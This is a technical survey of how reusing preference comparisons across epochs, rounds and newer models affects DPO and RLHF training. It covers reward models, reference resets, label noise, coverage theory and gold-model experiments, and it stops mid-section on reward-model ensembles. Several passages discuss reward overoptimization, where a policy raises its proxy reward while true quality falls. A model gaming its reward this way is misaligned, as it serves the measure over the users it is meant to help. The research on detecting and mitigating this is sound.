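# Diminishing and negative returns from reusing the same preference data across training rounds

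## How preference data are used, and four ways they are reused

Preference data are records of which of two responses a person, or another model, judged to be better. Developers of large language models use them in post-training, the stage that makes a model useful after pre-training has taught it to predict text from the web. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) divides post-training into three methods: imitation of good example answers (supervised fine-tuning), preference tuning, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. Preference tuning covers qualities that no automatic check can score, such as tone or whether a summary keeps what matters. People struggle to write down rules for these qualities but can usually tell which of two attempts is better.

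Comparisons take time and money to collect, so developers often reuse them. They do this in several ways, which can fail for different reasons. Telling these apart requires knowing how comparisons are used in training.

### From a judgment to a reward model

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one labeled as chosen and the other as rejected. In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, for example, one prompt is a Reddit post by a 28-year-old man who wants to take up gymnastics and wonders whether it is too late. Suppose a model writes two short summaries of the post. A contractor reads the post and picks one of the summaries, and that choice is the label.

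Developers vary this procedure. In Meta's version for Llama 3, described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), two different models each wrote a response, and annotators graded their preference on four levels from "marginally better" to "significantly better". Sometimes they also edited the preferred response to create a better third one. For InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI's labelers ranked four to nine responses at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. The labels are noisy, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that any two of these labelers agreed about 73% of the time.

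The next step in the classic procedure is to fit a reward model, a model that gives any response a numerical score. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt, r(x, A) is the score of response A to that prompt, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it. Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible under the reward model by minimizing −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), averaged over all pairs, where y⁺ is the chosen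 response and y⁻ the rejected one.

### From a reward model to a better policy

The language model that developers want to improve is the policy. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy writes responses to prompts, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The prompts at this stage need no human labels. For InstructGPT, OpenAI used 33,000 prompts with ranked responses to train the reward model and 31,000 without any to train the policy. The objective is to maximize

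E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

E is the average over prompts x and over the responses y that the policy π generates. The reference model π_ref is fixed, and is normally the policy as it was before this stage began. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. It is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's own responses, and its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. The coefficient β sets how much reward is subtracted for each nat. At β = 0.1, a policy that has moved 10 nats must have gained more than one point of average reward to score higher on this objective than the reference model.

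The penalty is there because the reward model is only an approximation. Its score, the proxy reward, stands in for the gold reward. The gold reward is the better standard that developers care about, such as ratings from people whose judgments were not used in training.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the separate reward model. For any reward r, the policy that maximizes the objective above has a known form: π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x). The last term is awkward to compute, but it is the same for both responses to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences, so it drops out. What remains is the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO), which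 trains the policy on the pairs themselves:

loss = −log σ(m), with m = β · (log(π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)))

The quantity m is the margin, the amount by which the model in training scores the chosen response above the rejected one.

For the two gymnastics summaries, with β = 0.1 (the value in Meta's Llama 3 recipe), the margin starts at 0 and the loss at 0.69, because the policy and the reference model are identical before training. If training makes the chosen summary more likely by 4 nats and the rejected one less likely by 6, the margin becomes 0.1 × (4 + 6) = 1, the implied chance that the chosen summary wins rises to 73%, and the loss falls to 0.31. The size of the pair's next update depends on a weight in the gradient, σ(−m), which has now fallen from 0.5 to 0.27. At a margin of 3 the weight is 0.05, about a tenth of its starting value, so a pair loses most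 of its influence once the policy ranks it confidently. The loss depends only on the gap between the two changes, which matters a good deal for reuse. If the chosen summary had become less likely by 5 nats and the rejected one by 15, the margin would also be 1, even though the policy had moved away from the summary that the contractor liked.

### Rounds, and why old pairs come back

Developers usually repeat this process. A round is one cycle of assembling preference data, fitting a model to them and producing a new policy. Meta ran six rounds for Llama 3. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions for a social chat product between January 2024 and September 2025, with Bradley-Terry reward models. New rounds usually add comparisons of responses that the latest policy generated. Such data are on-policy, while responses from another or an earlier model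 are off-policy. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), practitioners often use "on-policy" to mean only that the responses came from the current family of models.

Fresh on-policy comparisons are hard to obtain continuously. Lambert describes a typical contract with a data vendor as six weeks of weekly deliveries, and work in high-demand areas such as mathematics must be booked weeks ahead. At a pace of fifteen chat models in about twenty months, or one about every six weeks, a developer could have a new model by the time a single contract ends. Each fresh comparison may also carry less information. Meta gathered over a million comparisons for its Llama 2 models in 14 weekly batches. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that the share of near-ties rose sharply as the models improved and annotators had to choose between two good answers.

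Teams outside the largest companies have another reason to reuse preference data. Rafailov and colleagues note that in practice one would rather reuse public preference datasets than generate new responses and collect new judgments. *StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2026) concerns Amazon's translation services, where human editors correct machine translations. Amazon cannot afford to collect new corrections for every new model in a pipeline that serves millions of text segments a month.

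### Four kinds of reuse

The table separates the four procedures by what repeats and what is new.

| Kind of reuse | What repeats | What is fresh |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated epochs | Prompts, responses and labels | Nothing but the changing weights of the model in training |
| Prolonged optimization against one reward model | The reward model, and often the prompts | The responses, which the policy writes as it trains and no person labels |
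| Carry-over between rounds | Prompts, responses and labels from earlier rounds | The new fit, plus any new pairs in the mix |
| Transfer to a newer model | Prompts, responses and labels | The model in training, and usually its reference model |

An epoch is one full pass over a dataset within a training run. Repeating epochs is the purest form of reuse because it adds no new information. Lambert notes that reward models are commonly trained for a single epoch to avoid overfitting, which is the fitting of accidental features of the training pairs. The number of epochs understates repetition when pairs share responses. OpenAI's developers at first shuffled all the pairs from each InstructGPT ranking into one dataset, so a response ranked among nine appeared in up to eight separate updates, and the reward model overfitted within a single epoch. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from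 each prompt as one unit.

Prolonged optimization against one reward model reuses the same human judgments, even though the policy produces new text at every step. OpenAI's summarization runs comprised a million such attempts. As Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi point out in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), the policy drifts away from the model whose responses the annotators compared, so the reward model has to score text unlike anything in its training data. If this continues long enough, the proxy reward keeps rising while true quality falls, which is called overoptimization. OpenAI's examples include a summary of a post about gymnastics that begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". Ordinary DPO has no separate reward model to score new text, so a longer run just means more epochs over the same pairs.

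Wolf and colleagues distinguish three ways to handle preference data between rounds. A developer can train the next reward model on only the latest comparisons, on all comparisons gathered so far, or on a sample from each round that keeps the total constant. If the developer keeps everything, reward-model training takes more compute with each round. For Llama 3, Meta trained the reward model on all available preference data but used only the latest batches for DPO. For its early assistant models, Anthropic mixed new comparisons with old ones and trained new reward models and policies each time.

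Anthropic also ran a controlled test of what the new comparisons contribute, reported in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). It trained one policy using about 44,000 older comparisons and another using an equally large mixture, in which a third of the comparisons were older and the rest were between responses from improved models. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. Because the two datasets were the same size, the advantage came from which comparisons they contained. The test does not show that the older comparisons had become useless, since they still made up a third of the better mixture.

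The effect of reuse also depends on where the policy starts each round. If it starts again from the supervised model, those weights have not been trained on the old pairs. If DPO continues from the last policy on the same pairs, the additional round is closer to training for more epochs. If the developer also resets the reference model to the current policy, every margin returns to zero, and pairs that had nearly stopped influencing training influence it as strongly as they did at first.

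Transfer to a newer model means training it on old pairs in which it wrote neither response. These data are stale when the current model has surpassed the one that produced the responses. Dhaipule and colleagues use a stricter definition. They compare the chosen response with what the current model would write for the same prompt, and call a dataset stale if, for a non-negligible share of prompts, the chosen response is better on a few dimensions of quality and worse on all the others. For example, an old human correction of a translation might follow the company's style guide more closely than the new model's version but still be a worse translation.

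Real projects combine these procedures. Dhaipule and colleagues trained a new model on old corrections for up to four epochs, which is both transfer and repetition. If such a run gives a disappointing result, researchers can't tell which of the two was responsible without a comparison run that varies only one of them.

### Diminishing returns, negative returns and exhaustion

Returns from all four kinds of reuse can be measured the same way. Let Q(n) be the quality of the policy after n units of reuse, where a unit may be an epoch, a fixed stretch of optimization or a round. A held-out judge, meaning a person or model whose judgments the developer kept out of training, measures this quality. The gain from the nth unit is Q(n) − Q(n−1). Returns are diminishing when gains shrink but stay positive, and negative when the next unit lowers quality.

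Suppose a policy starts with a 50% win rate against a fixed opponent and reaches 58%, 62%, 62.5% and 58% after one, two, three and four epochs. The gains are 8, 4, 0.5 and −4.5 points. If each win rate rests on 2,000 separate judgments, the standard error of the difference between two of them is about 1.6 points. The second epoch therefore brought a smaller but measurable gain, the third brought no measurable gain, and the fourth made the policy worse. The dataset is exhausted after two epochs, meaning that its further use no longer yields a measurable gain for the given model on held-out judgments. This depends partly on the size of the evaluation, since a larger one might detect the half-point gain.

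Performance on the training pairs cannot replace the held-out judge. *Zephyr* (2023) reports that its chat model's accuracy on those pairs reached 100% after one epoch of DPO, a textbook sign of overfitting, but that the strongest model came from three epochs. The pairs were therefore still useful after the model had learned to rank them all correctly.

Whether preference data are exhausted also depends on the model, the goal and the training method. With the old English-to-Hindi corrections at Amazon, DPO changed the share of translations that passed every automated quality check by −0.4 points, well within the noise. On the same data, an objective that Dhaipule and colleagues designed for stale pairs raised that share by 14.9 points. When professional translators checked the improved model's output, the share that passed on style was 15.9 points higher, but the share that passed on accuracy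 was 3.5 points lower. There was therefore good reason to reuse those corrections to improve style, but not if only accuracy mattered.

The usefulness of the preference data for Olmo 3, an openly released model, also depended on the training method. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that imitating the chosen responses made the model worse on every evaluation, apparently because it had already trained on better ones. DPO on the same responses, each paired with one from a much weaker model, brought strong gains in mathematics and code. Another team later reused these pairs for a newer model with a mixture-of-experts design, in which only some parts of the network process each word. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) reports that plain DPO lowered that model's benchmark accuracy, though the same recipe had no such effect on a conventional model. When the team switched off the mechanisms that spread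 work evenly across the experts, DPO improved helpfulness and preserved reasoning, so the earlier drop in accuracy did not mean that the pairs were no longer useful.

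## What theory predicts when a fixed set of comparisons is reused

The formulas behind RLHF and DPO imply that reusing the same comparisons can stop helping. Resetting the reference model each round can exaggerate old judgments. Repeated passes can shift learning toward mislabeled pairs and increase margins without limit. Reuse also adds no judgments about responses missing from the dataset. These predictions depend on assumptions, some of which real training runs violate.

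### Resetting the reference model counts the same judgments again

Suppose a developer trains a policy against a reward model, makes the result the new reference model, and then trains against the same reward model again. As in the derivation of DPO, the optimal policy is proportional to the reference model times exp(r/β), so the first round ends at

π₁(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

In the second round π₁ takes the place of π₀, and the exponents add up:

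π₂(y|x) ∝ π₁(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(2r(x, y)/β)

After k rounds the exponent is k · r/β, or r/(β/k), so k rounds at penalty strength β have the same optimum as one round with a penalty k times weaker. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch et al., 2026) derives this for reward models, and *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (Shu, Wei et al., 2026) derives it for rewards from automatic checks.

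Suppose a prompt has two equally likely responses, the reward model mistakenly scores the worse one a full point higher, and β is 0.5. If each round uses the previous round's policy as its reference, it multiplies the odds of the worse response by exp(1/0.5), or about 7.4. The probability of that response rises from 50% to 88% after one round, 98.2% after two and 99.75% after three. If the original model stayed the reference throughout, the optimum would be 88% in every round, and repeating the round would change nothing. The penalty restrains the policy so little because it measures only the latest step. The KL divergences for the three steps are 0.33, 0.07 and 0.01 nats, but the final policy is 0.68 nats from the original model.

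DPO behaves the same way when it reuses the same pairs. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the logistic loss is lowest when the margin equals the log-odds of the preference. If 80% of people prefer response A, the odds are 4 to 1 and the ideal margin is log 4, about 1.39. Resetting the reference model to the current policy returns the margin to zero, and training on the same pairs then pushes the policy toward another 1.39. Without any new preference data, two rounds push the policy as far as one round would if 94% of people preferred A, and three rounds push it as far as if 98.5% did.

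This argument assumes that each round reaches its optimum and that the reward, or the set of preferences, stays the same. Fresh comparisons break the second assumption, so the argument doesn't apply to iterative training with new data. Amplification helps when the reward is right, because more rounds then bring the policy closer to the best response. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) proves steady progress toward the optimal policy for iterated DPO with exact access to the true preference probabilities. With noisy labels, the bias from one round enters the next reference model and may grow from there, as *TPMM-DPO* (2026) points out. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) treats the reference model as a setting that the developer chooses. A fixed reference model keeps the search near the initial policy, whereas updating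 it every round limits each step but not the total distance from that policy.

Ackermann and colleagues also tested how well the algebra holds in training. They used Reddit summaries, with a separate reward model supplying both the training labels and the gold reward. One run reset its reference model every 200 steps at β = 0.3, and the other kept the original reference at β = 0.06. After 1,200 steps the two runs had similar proxy rewards, roughly as the formula predicts, but the run with resets had a significantly higher gold reward. No value of β without resets matched it. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the difference to the path of training: long stretches between resets seem to lead the policy to regions where small changes to its weights barely alter the reward, and where the reward model is more accurate. In the same experiments, DPO gained little from resets, which changed win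 rates by −1.4 to +1.8 points across four models. The β/k result therefore gives a reasonable estimate of how hard a policy ends up optimizing its reward model, but not of how good its responses will be.

### Later passes learn more from the wrong pairs

Repeating epochs with a fixed reference model doesn't change the optimum, but it does change how much each pair contributes to the updates. As the model improves, the weight σ(−m) shrinks for correctly labeled pairs but grows for mislabeled ones, because a model that better predicts people's preferences more strongly favors the response that the wrong label marks as rejected.

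Suppose 10% of labels are flipped and the model otherwise ranks every pair correctly, by the same margin M. A correctly labeled pair then has weight σ(−M) and a flipped one σ(M). The second is e^M times the first, so flipped pairs supply this share of the total weight:

0.1 · e^M / (0.1 · e^M + 0.9)

| Margin M | Weight of a correct pair | Weight of a flipped pair | Share of total weight from flipped pairs |
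|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 10% |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 23% |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 45% |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 69% |

The true error rate may well be higher than 10%. If all labels had the same independent chance of departing from the majority view, that chance would have to be about 16% to produce the 73% agreement between InstructGPT's labelers, and such labels would supply 59% of the weight at a margin of 2. (Some of these departures are reasonable differences in taste, of course, and not mistakes.)

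With 10% of the labels flipped, flipped and correct pairs balance at a margin of log 9, about 2.2, where the implied probability is exactly 90%. If the model could not tell the flipped pairs apart, training would settle there, and the large share of the weight on flipped pairs would help prevent overconfidence. But a large language model can memorize individual pairs, so it can keep widening the margin on the correct pairs while learning each flipped pair as an exception. It has little opportunity to do this on the first pass, when every pair is new, and more on every later one. We would therefore expect early passes to teach mostly the general preference and later ones mostly the exceptions.

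How soon this happens depends on factors the calculation leaves out. Real margins differ from pair to pair, and labeling errors are more common among near-ties than among clear cases. The size of an update also depends on more than the weight, since some texts shift a model's parameters much more than others.

A different loss can reduce the damage. *SquareχPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the log loss with a squared loss on the predicted probability and analyzes its robustness to corrupted labels. For the simplest loss of this type, (1 − σ(m))², the flipped pairs' share of the weight is the same as in the table. However, their absolute weight falls to about a third of its starting value at a margin of 3, whereas under the log loss it nearly doubles. Late passes then do less harm because they change the model less overall.

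Resetting the reference model also brings the flipped pairs' share back to 10%. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) recommends updating the reference because very large margins leave almost no gradient to learn from. That method presents pairs in successive stages of a curriculum. Training on the same pairs again after a reset counts their labels a second time.

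### When all the labels agree, the margin has no limit

The ideal margin between two responses is the log-odds that people prefer one to the other, so it is finite if 80% prefer that response and infinite if everyone does. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) work out what unanimous preference means for DPO in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. The loss −log σ(m) falls as the margin m rises and never reaches a minimum. Since m is β times a difference of log-probability ratios, that difference must grow without limit for any positive β. The optimum therefore gives the rejected response a probability of zero, whatever the nominal strength of the KL penalty.

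Unanimous preferences are normal in a finite dataset. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues note that a true preference of 80% can easily look like 100% in a small sample. With three independent labels per pair, all three would favor the majority's choice 51% of the time. With a single label, which is what many datasets have, the recorded preference is always 0% or 100%. At β = 0.1, a known 80% preference shifts the odds between two responses by a factor of 4¹⁰, or about a million, and then stops, whereas the shift from a single label has no limit.

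The argument assumes that the policy can adjust each response's probability independently and that training continues until the loss cannot fall further. Neither is true of a language model trained for a few epochs. Its parameters affect many responses at once, so conflicting labels on similar pairs can keep the margins small. The margin also grows more slowly as it gets larger, because the weight σ(−m) shrinks roughly as e^(−m). If all else stayed equal, each additional point of margin would take about 2.7 times as many updates as the one before. Stopping early therefore regularizes the policy, and the number of epochs partly controls how far it moves from the reference model, which β was meant to control.

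Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues use the same reasoning to suggest why RLHF may be more robust than DPO, which has no separate reward model. The ideal reward gap for a one-sided pair is also infinite in RLHF, but developers regularize the reward model and stop training before it fits the labels perfectly. The underfitted reward model gives finite scores, so the KL penalty in the next stage still works.

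Identity preference optimization (IPO) replaces the log-odds of the preference probability with the probability itself, which cannot exceed 1. In practice, this gives each pair a finite target. The policy should raise the log-probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one by 1/(2β) nats more than the reference model does, and the loss penalizes overshooting as well as falling short. At β = 0.1 the target is 5 nats, or a factor of about 148 in the odds. Once a pair reaches its target, more epochs in the same round create no incentive to widen the gap. Resetting the reference model to the current policy does, because the next 5 nats are measured from the new position, so the gap can still accumulate across rounds.

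A growing margin also doesn't guarantee that the chosen response is becoming more likely, a problem that Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, call "likelihood underdetermination". Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, give a minimal example with three responses, a, b and c, whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The reference model produces them with probabilities 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, and the dataset holds one comparison, in which a beat b. DPO's loss is at its minimum whenever b has probability zero, no matter how the remaining probability is divided between a and c. One solution that minimizes the loss gives a and c half each, raising the probability of c from 0.1 to 0.5 even though c was never judged. The policy then fits the data perfectly, but its average true reward is 0.5, compared with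 0.675 for the reference model.

### More passes do not add judgments on missing responses

Statistical theory describes this problem in terms of coverage, meaning how well the responses in the dataset represent those that a policy would write. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, measure it with the coefficient

C(π) = E[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

where the average runs over responses written by π, and the reference model is assumed to have produced the data. The coefficient is 1 for the reference model itself. Suppose the reference model gives a good answer to a prompt half the time. A policy that always gives this answer has a coefficient of 2. A policy that always gives some odd answer that the reference model produces once in 10,000 attempts has a coefficient of 10,000.

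These coefficients determine how much data a training method needs. Under single-policy concentrability, the number of comparisons needed to match a particular good policy depends only on that policy's coefficient, which is 2 in the example. Under all-policy concentrability, it depends on the largest coefficient of any policy the method might select, here 10,000. Which requirement applies depends on how the method handles uncertain reward estimates. A set of 1,000 comparisons for this prompt contains 2,000 responses, and the odd answer is probably not among them, in which case its fitted reward is a guess. Methods that take all their estimates at face value, such as DPO and ordinary RLHF, will choose the odd answer if that guess happens to be high. They can avoid this only with a dataset large enough to make such errors unlikely for every response.

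Another epoch does not help because the loss is a sum over recorded pairs. The score of a response that appears in none of them can change only as a side effect of fitting those pairs, and no term in the sum measures whether that change was right. Shu and colleagues analyze the case where a policy can produce only responses in the dataset. On the KL-penalized objective, such a policy falls short of the ideal policy by at least β · log(1/P), where P is the probability that the ideal policy assigns to the stored responses. If those responses account for 20% of the ideal policy's output and β is 0.5, the shortfall is at least 0.8 points of reward. Extra epochs can reduce the shortfall to that minimum but not below it. They studied weighted imitation of responses that a program can check, so the result applies only partly to preference training. A model trained on preference pairs can still write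 responses outside the dataset and may generalize well to them, but the dataset provides no way to detect when it generalizes badly.

Huang and colleagues argue that overoptimization comes partly from missing information and partly from current methods making poor use of the data they have, and that pessimism can correct the second problem. A pessimistic method judges each policy by the least favorable estimate consistent with the data. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the idea with two responses. If one has a slightly higher estimated reward but its estimate is much more uncertain, the other is the more sensible choice.

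Huang and colleagues build pessimism into DPO by replacing log z with z + log z, where z is the ratio of the policy's probability for a response to the reference model's. This corresponds to adding a chi-squared penalty, which rises much faster than KL when a policy strongly favors responses that the reference model rarely produced. Suppose training at β = 0.1 creates a margin of 1 only by raising the probability of the chosen response. That response must become about 22,000 times as likely as before under DPO's formula, but only about 9 times as likely under the modified one. The method also clips the margin, which limits the incentive to keep widening it on one-sided pairs.

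In return, the method needs a number of comparisons that depends only on the coverage of the policy it is meant to match. Huang and colleagues construct a case in which the method's shortfall shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons, while DPO's shrinks only as 1/log n, even with the best β. Starting from 1,000 comparisons, halving the shortfall would take a total of 4,000 with the method and a million with DPO. They built the case to separate the two methods, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary datasets.

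The guarantee requires that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, that rewards be bounded, and that the model be able to represent the relevant optimum. The best β also depends on quantities that a developer does not know, and Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to choose it from data. In their small test on Reddit summaries, four epochs gave worse results than one for both DPO and the pessimistic method, but the pessimistic method declined less. After one epoch at β = 0.05, DPO won 55.8% of comparisons and the pessimistic method won 56.5%. After four epochs, DPO had fallen to 38.0% and the pessimistic method to 48.0%.

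Liu and colleagues introduce pessimism differently. Their method chooses the best policy against an adversarial reward model, which must fit the comparisons but otherwise gives the policy's responses as little reward as possible. In practice this reduces to DPO plus a term that imitates good responses, such as the chosen ones. In the three-response example, the extra term moves all the probability to response a. Huang and colleagues dispute the method's general guarantee, showing that it requires a convexity condition that language models do not meet, and give a case where the combined loss fails without it. Adding the imitation term may still be sensible, since it directly counters the loss of probability on chosen responses.

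The chi-squared guarantee also assumes that the reference model wrote the responses in the dataset. This assumption fails when a developer applies old pairs to a newer model or resets the reference between rounds, and the ratio π/π_ref then no longer measures how well the data cover the policy. Barla and colleagues point out that such mismatches are common, because many public datasets contain responses from proprietary models whose probabilities outsiders cannot compute. Their alternative trains several models on separate parts of the data and favors responses on which the models agree. Any form of pessimism only keeps a policy close to what the data support, so developers still need new judgments to find out whether an untested kind of response is better.

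### Why results on repeated epochs do not carry over directly

Another body of theory on repeated data is more encouraging, though it concerns simpler problems. In *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More*, Yan, Wen and colleagues (2025) studied linear regression, in which a model predicts a number as a weighted sum of inputs. They defined the effective reuse rate as how many times larger a dataset would have to be for one pass over it to match K passes over N examples, with the learning rate tuned for each case. If the rate is 3 after four epochs, those four passes work as well as one pass over three times as much data.

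For small K, the rate is close to K, so a repeated example is worth nearly as much as a fresh one. Once K is large compared with log N, the rate levels off at a ceiling proportional to log N. Larger datasets can therefore benefit from more repetition, but the ceiling rises slowly. Going from 10,000 to a million examples raises it by half. These results assume that the input data has some minimum variation in every direction and that K is small relative to N. With Zipf-distributed data, in which a few features are very common and most are rare, the ceiling grows as a power of N instead. The logarithmic ceiling also requires a constant learning rate. If the learning rate decays during training, a single pass already comes within a constant factor of the best possible result, so repetition can add less.

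Pretraining results are broadly consistent with this. Yan and colleagues trained language models on up to 200 billion repeated tokens (word fragments). Repetition was almost as good as new text for the first few epochs and then leveled off, after a number of epochs that rose linearly with log N. An earlier formula, which Muennighoff and colleagues fitted to pretraining runs in 2023, estimates that K epochs on one dataset are worth 1 + 15.39 · (1 − e^(−(K−1)/15.39)) new datasets of the same size. Four epochs are therefore worth 3.7 datasets, sixteen are worth 10.6, and no number of epochs is worth more than 16.4. Yan and colleagues criticize the formula for giving the same answer for every dataset size.

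The finding that four epochs are nearly as good as fresh data does not necessarily extend to preference datasets. The regression problem has a finite solution, so with a well-tuned learning rate further passes approach a plateau where they stop helping but do no harm, whereas a one-sided preference pair has no finite solution. Regression and pretraining are also evaluated on the same kind of data used for training, while a policy is judged on its own responses, which change as it trains. The closest match to those settings is a reward model scored on held-out pairs from its own dataset, but even a plateau in its accuracy would not show how it performs once a policy has moved away from those pairs.

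Preference data can also contain a kind of error that the regression analysis excludes. The Bradley-Terry model gives each response a single score, so the odds that people prefer A to C must equal the odds for A over B times the odds for B over C. If 70% of people prefer A to B and 70% prefer B to C, then 84% must prefer A to C. If the real figure is 70%, no set of scores fits all three percentages, even though the ranking of A, B and C is consistent. More passes over the data do not remove this error, and Wills and colleagues show that it remains however large the model becomes.

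None of these results can be used to calculate how many epochs to train for on a real dataset. That number would depend on the rate and pattern of labeling errors, how quickly the model memorizes pairs, how it generalizes to unseen responses, and how well the data cover the policies it might become. Measuring that coverage requires knowing which responses are good, which is what the comparisons were supposed to reveal. Zephyr's developers got their strongest model from three epochs of DPO, while in Huang and colleagues' summarization runs, a second epoch at β = 0.05 cut DPO's win rate from 55.8% to 50.3%. The theory is compatible with both outcomes, but neither team could have used it to calculate its result in advance.

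## Experiments with simulated annotators

Finding the point where reuse stops helping requires judging a policy's responses repeatedly as it trains, which would take far more human ratings than most research groups can afford. Many experiments therefore replace people with a large "gold" reward model and treat its scores as the truth. The gold model labels the comparisons, a smaller proxy reward model learns from those labels, and the policy trains to raise the proxy's score. Because the gold model can score any response cheaply, researchers can plot both proxy and gold reward throughout training.

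### How far one reward model can take a policy

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) established the design for this kind of experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Their gold model was a reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project, and their proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs, always marking the response with the higher gold score as chosen. The researchers then optimized against each proxy using reinforcement learning, mostly without a KL penalty, and best-of-n sampling. In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates n responses to a prompt and the proxy selects the one with the highest score, while the policy's weights stay fixed. A larger n means stronger optimization. The KL divergence from the original policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.9 nats for n = 1,000.

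With both methods, gold reward rose at first and later fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fit the gain in gold reward:

best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (α − β · log d)

Here α sets how fast gold reward rises early on, and β sets how strongly the proxy's errors pull it down later. Both are fitted constants that can vary with the method, the size of the proxy and the number of comparisons. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and it then held in an experiment that went up to n = 60,000. The formulas imply the following shares of the largest achievable gain:

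| KL divergence, relative to its value at the peak | Best-of-n sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 75% | 85% |
| Equal | 100% | 100% |
| Twice | 83% | 92% |
| Four times | 0% | 61% |

Most of the gain therefore comes early, so a developer who stops well before the peak loses little. The two columns have different peaks because reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence for the same improvement. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and related methods when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace gold reward, though a quadratic in d fits about as well.

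Noise in the proxy would explain diminishing returns but not negative ones. If the proxy score equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and the gold reward and noise are normally distributed with the same variance, each extra point of proxy reward brings half a point of gold reward on average, however far the optimization goes. Gao and colleagues prove this and attribute the observed decline mainly to the policy's drift away from the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

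Training proxy reward models on more comparisons raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. To test whether the small datasets had provided too few training updates, Gao and colleagues trained a proxy for four epochs instead of one. The gold score did not change, whereas one epoch over four times as many comparisons raised it substantially. The labels in this test contained no errors, however, so the proxy had no mislabeled pairs to memorize on later passes. Repetition could do more harm with human labels, some of which are wrong.

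New comparisons bring diminishing returns too. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive an upper limit on the gain in gold reward:

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

σ is the standard deviation of gold reward across responses, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. If M is 100,000 and p is 1%, the logarithm is 7.6, so the limit stops rising after 7.6 nats, at 3.9 standard deviations. Quadrupling the comparisons raises it only to 4.2. The limit applies to any method of learning from the comparisons, which means that extra passes cannot lift it. But the derivation assumes that the rewards of different responses are independent, so that a comparison teaches nothing about responses outside it. Real reward models do generalize, and the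 limit is best read as a guide to the shape of the curve.

Aouad and colleagues then tested that shape with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, each used once. For each dataset size, they recorded the highest gold reward reached at any level of optimization. Without label noise, a curve based on √log M explained 97% to 99% of the variation. For the smallest proxy, log M fit almost as well (99.0% against 99.2%), while a straight line in M explained only 57%. The exact formula is therefore uncertain, but the reward clearly grows less than proportionally with dataset size. These experiments only selected or reweighted responses from a fixed policy, so they do not show how a policy in training would behave.

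### Getting more from the same comparisons with ensembles

A developer without new comparisons can still use the existing ones more cautiously. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data, varying only the random starting values of the output layer and the order of the data. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters and the gold model had 7 billion. In some runs, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to approximate disagreement among human annotators.

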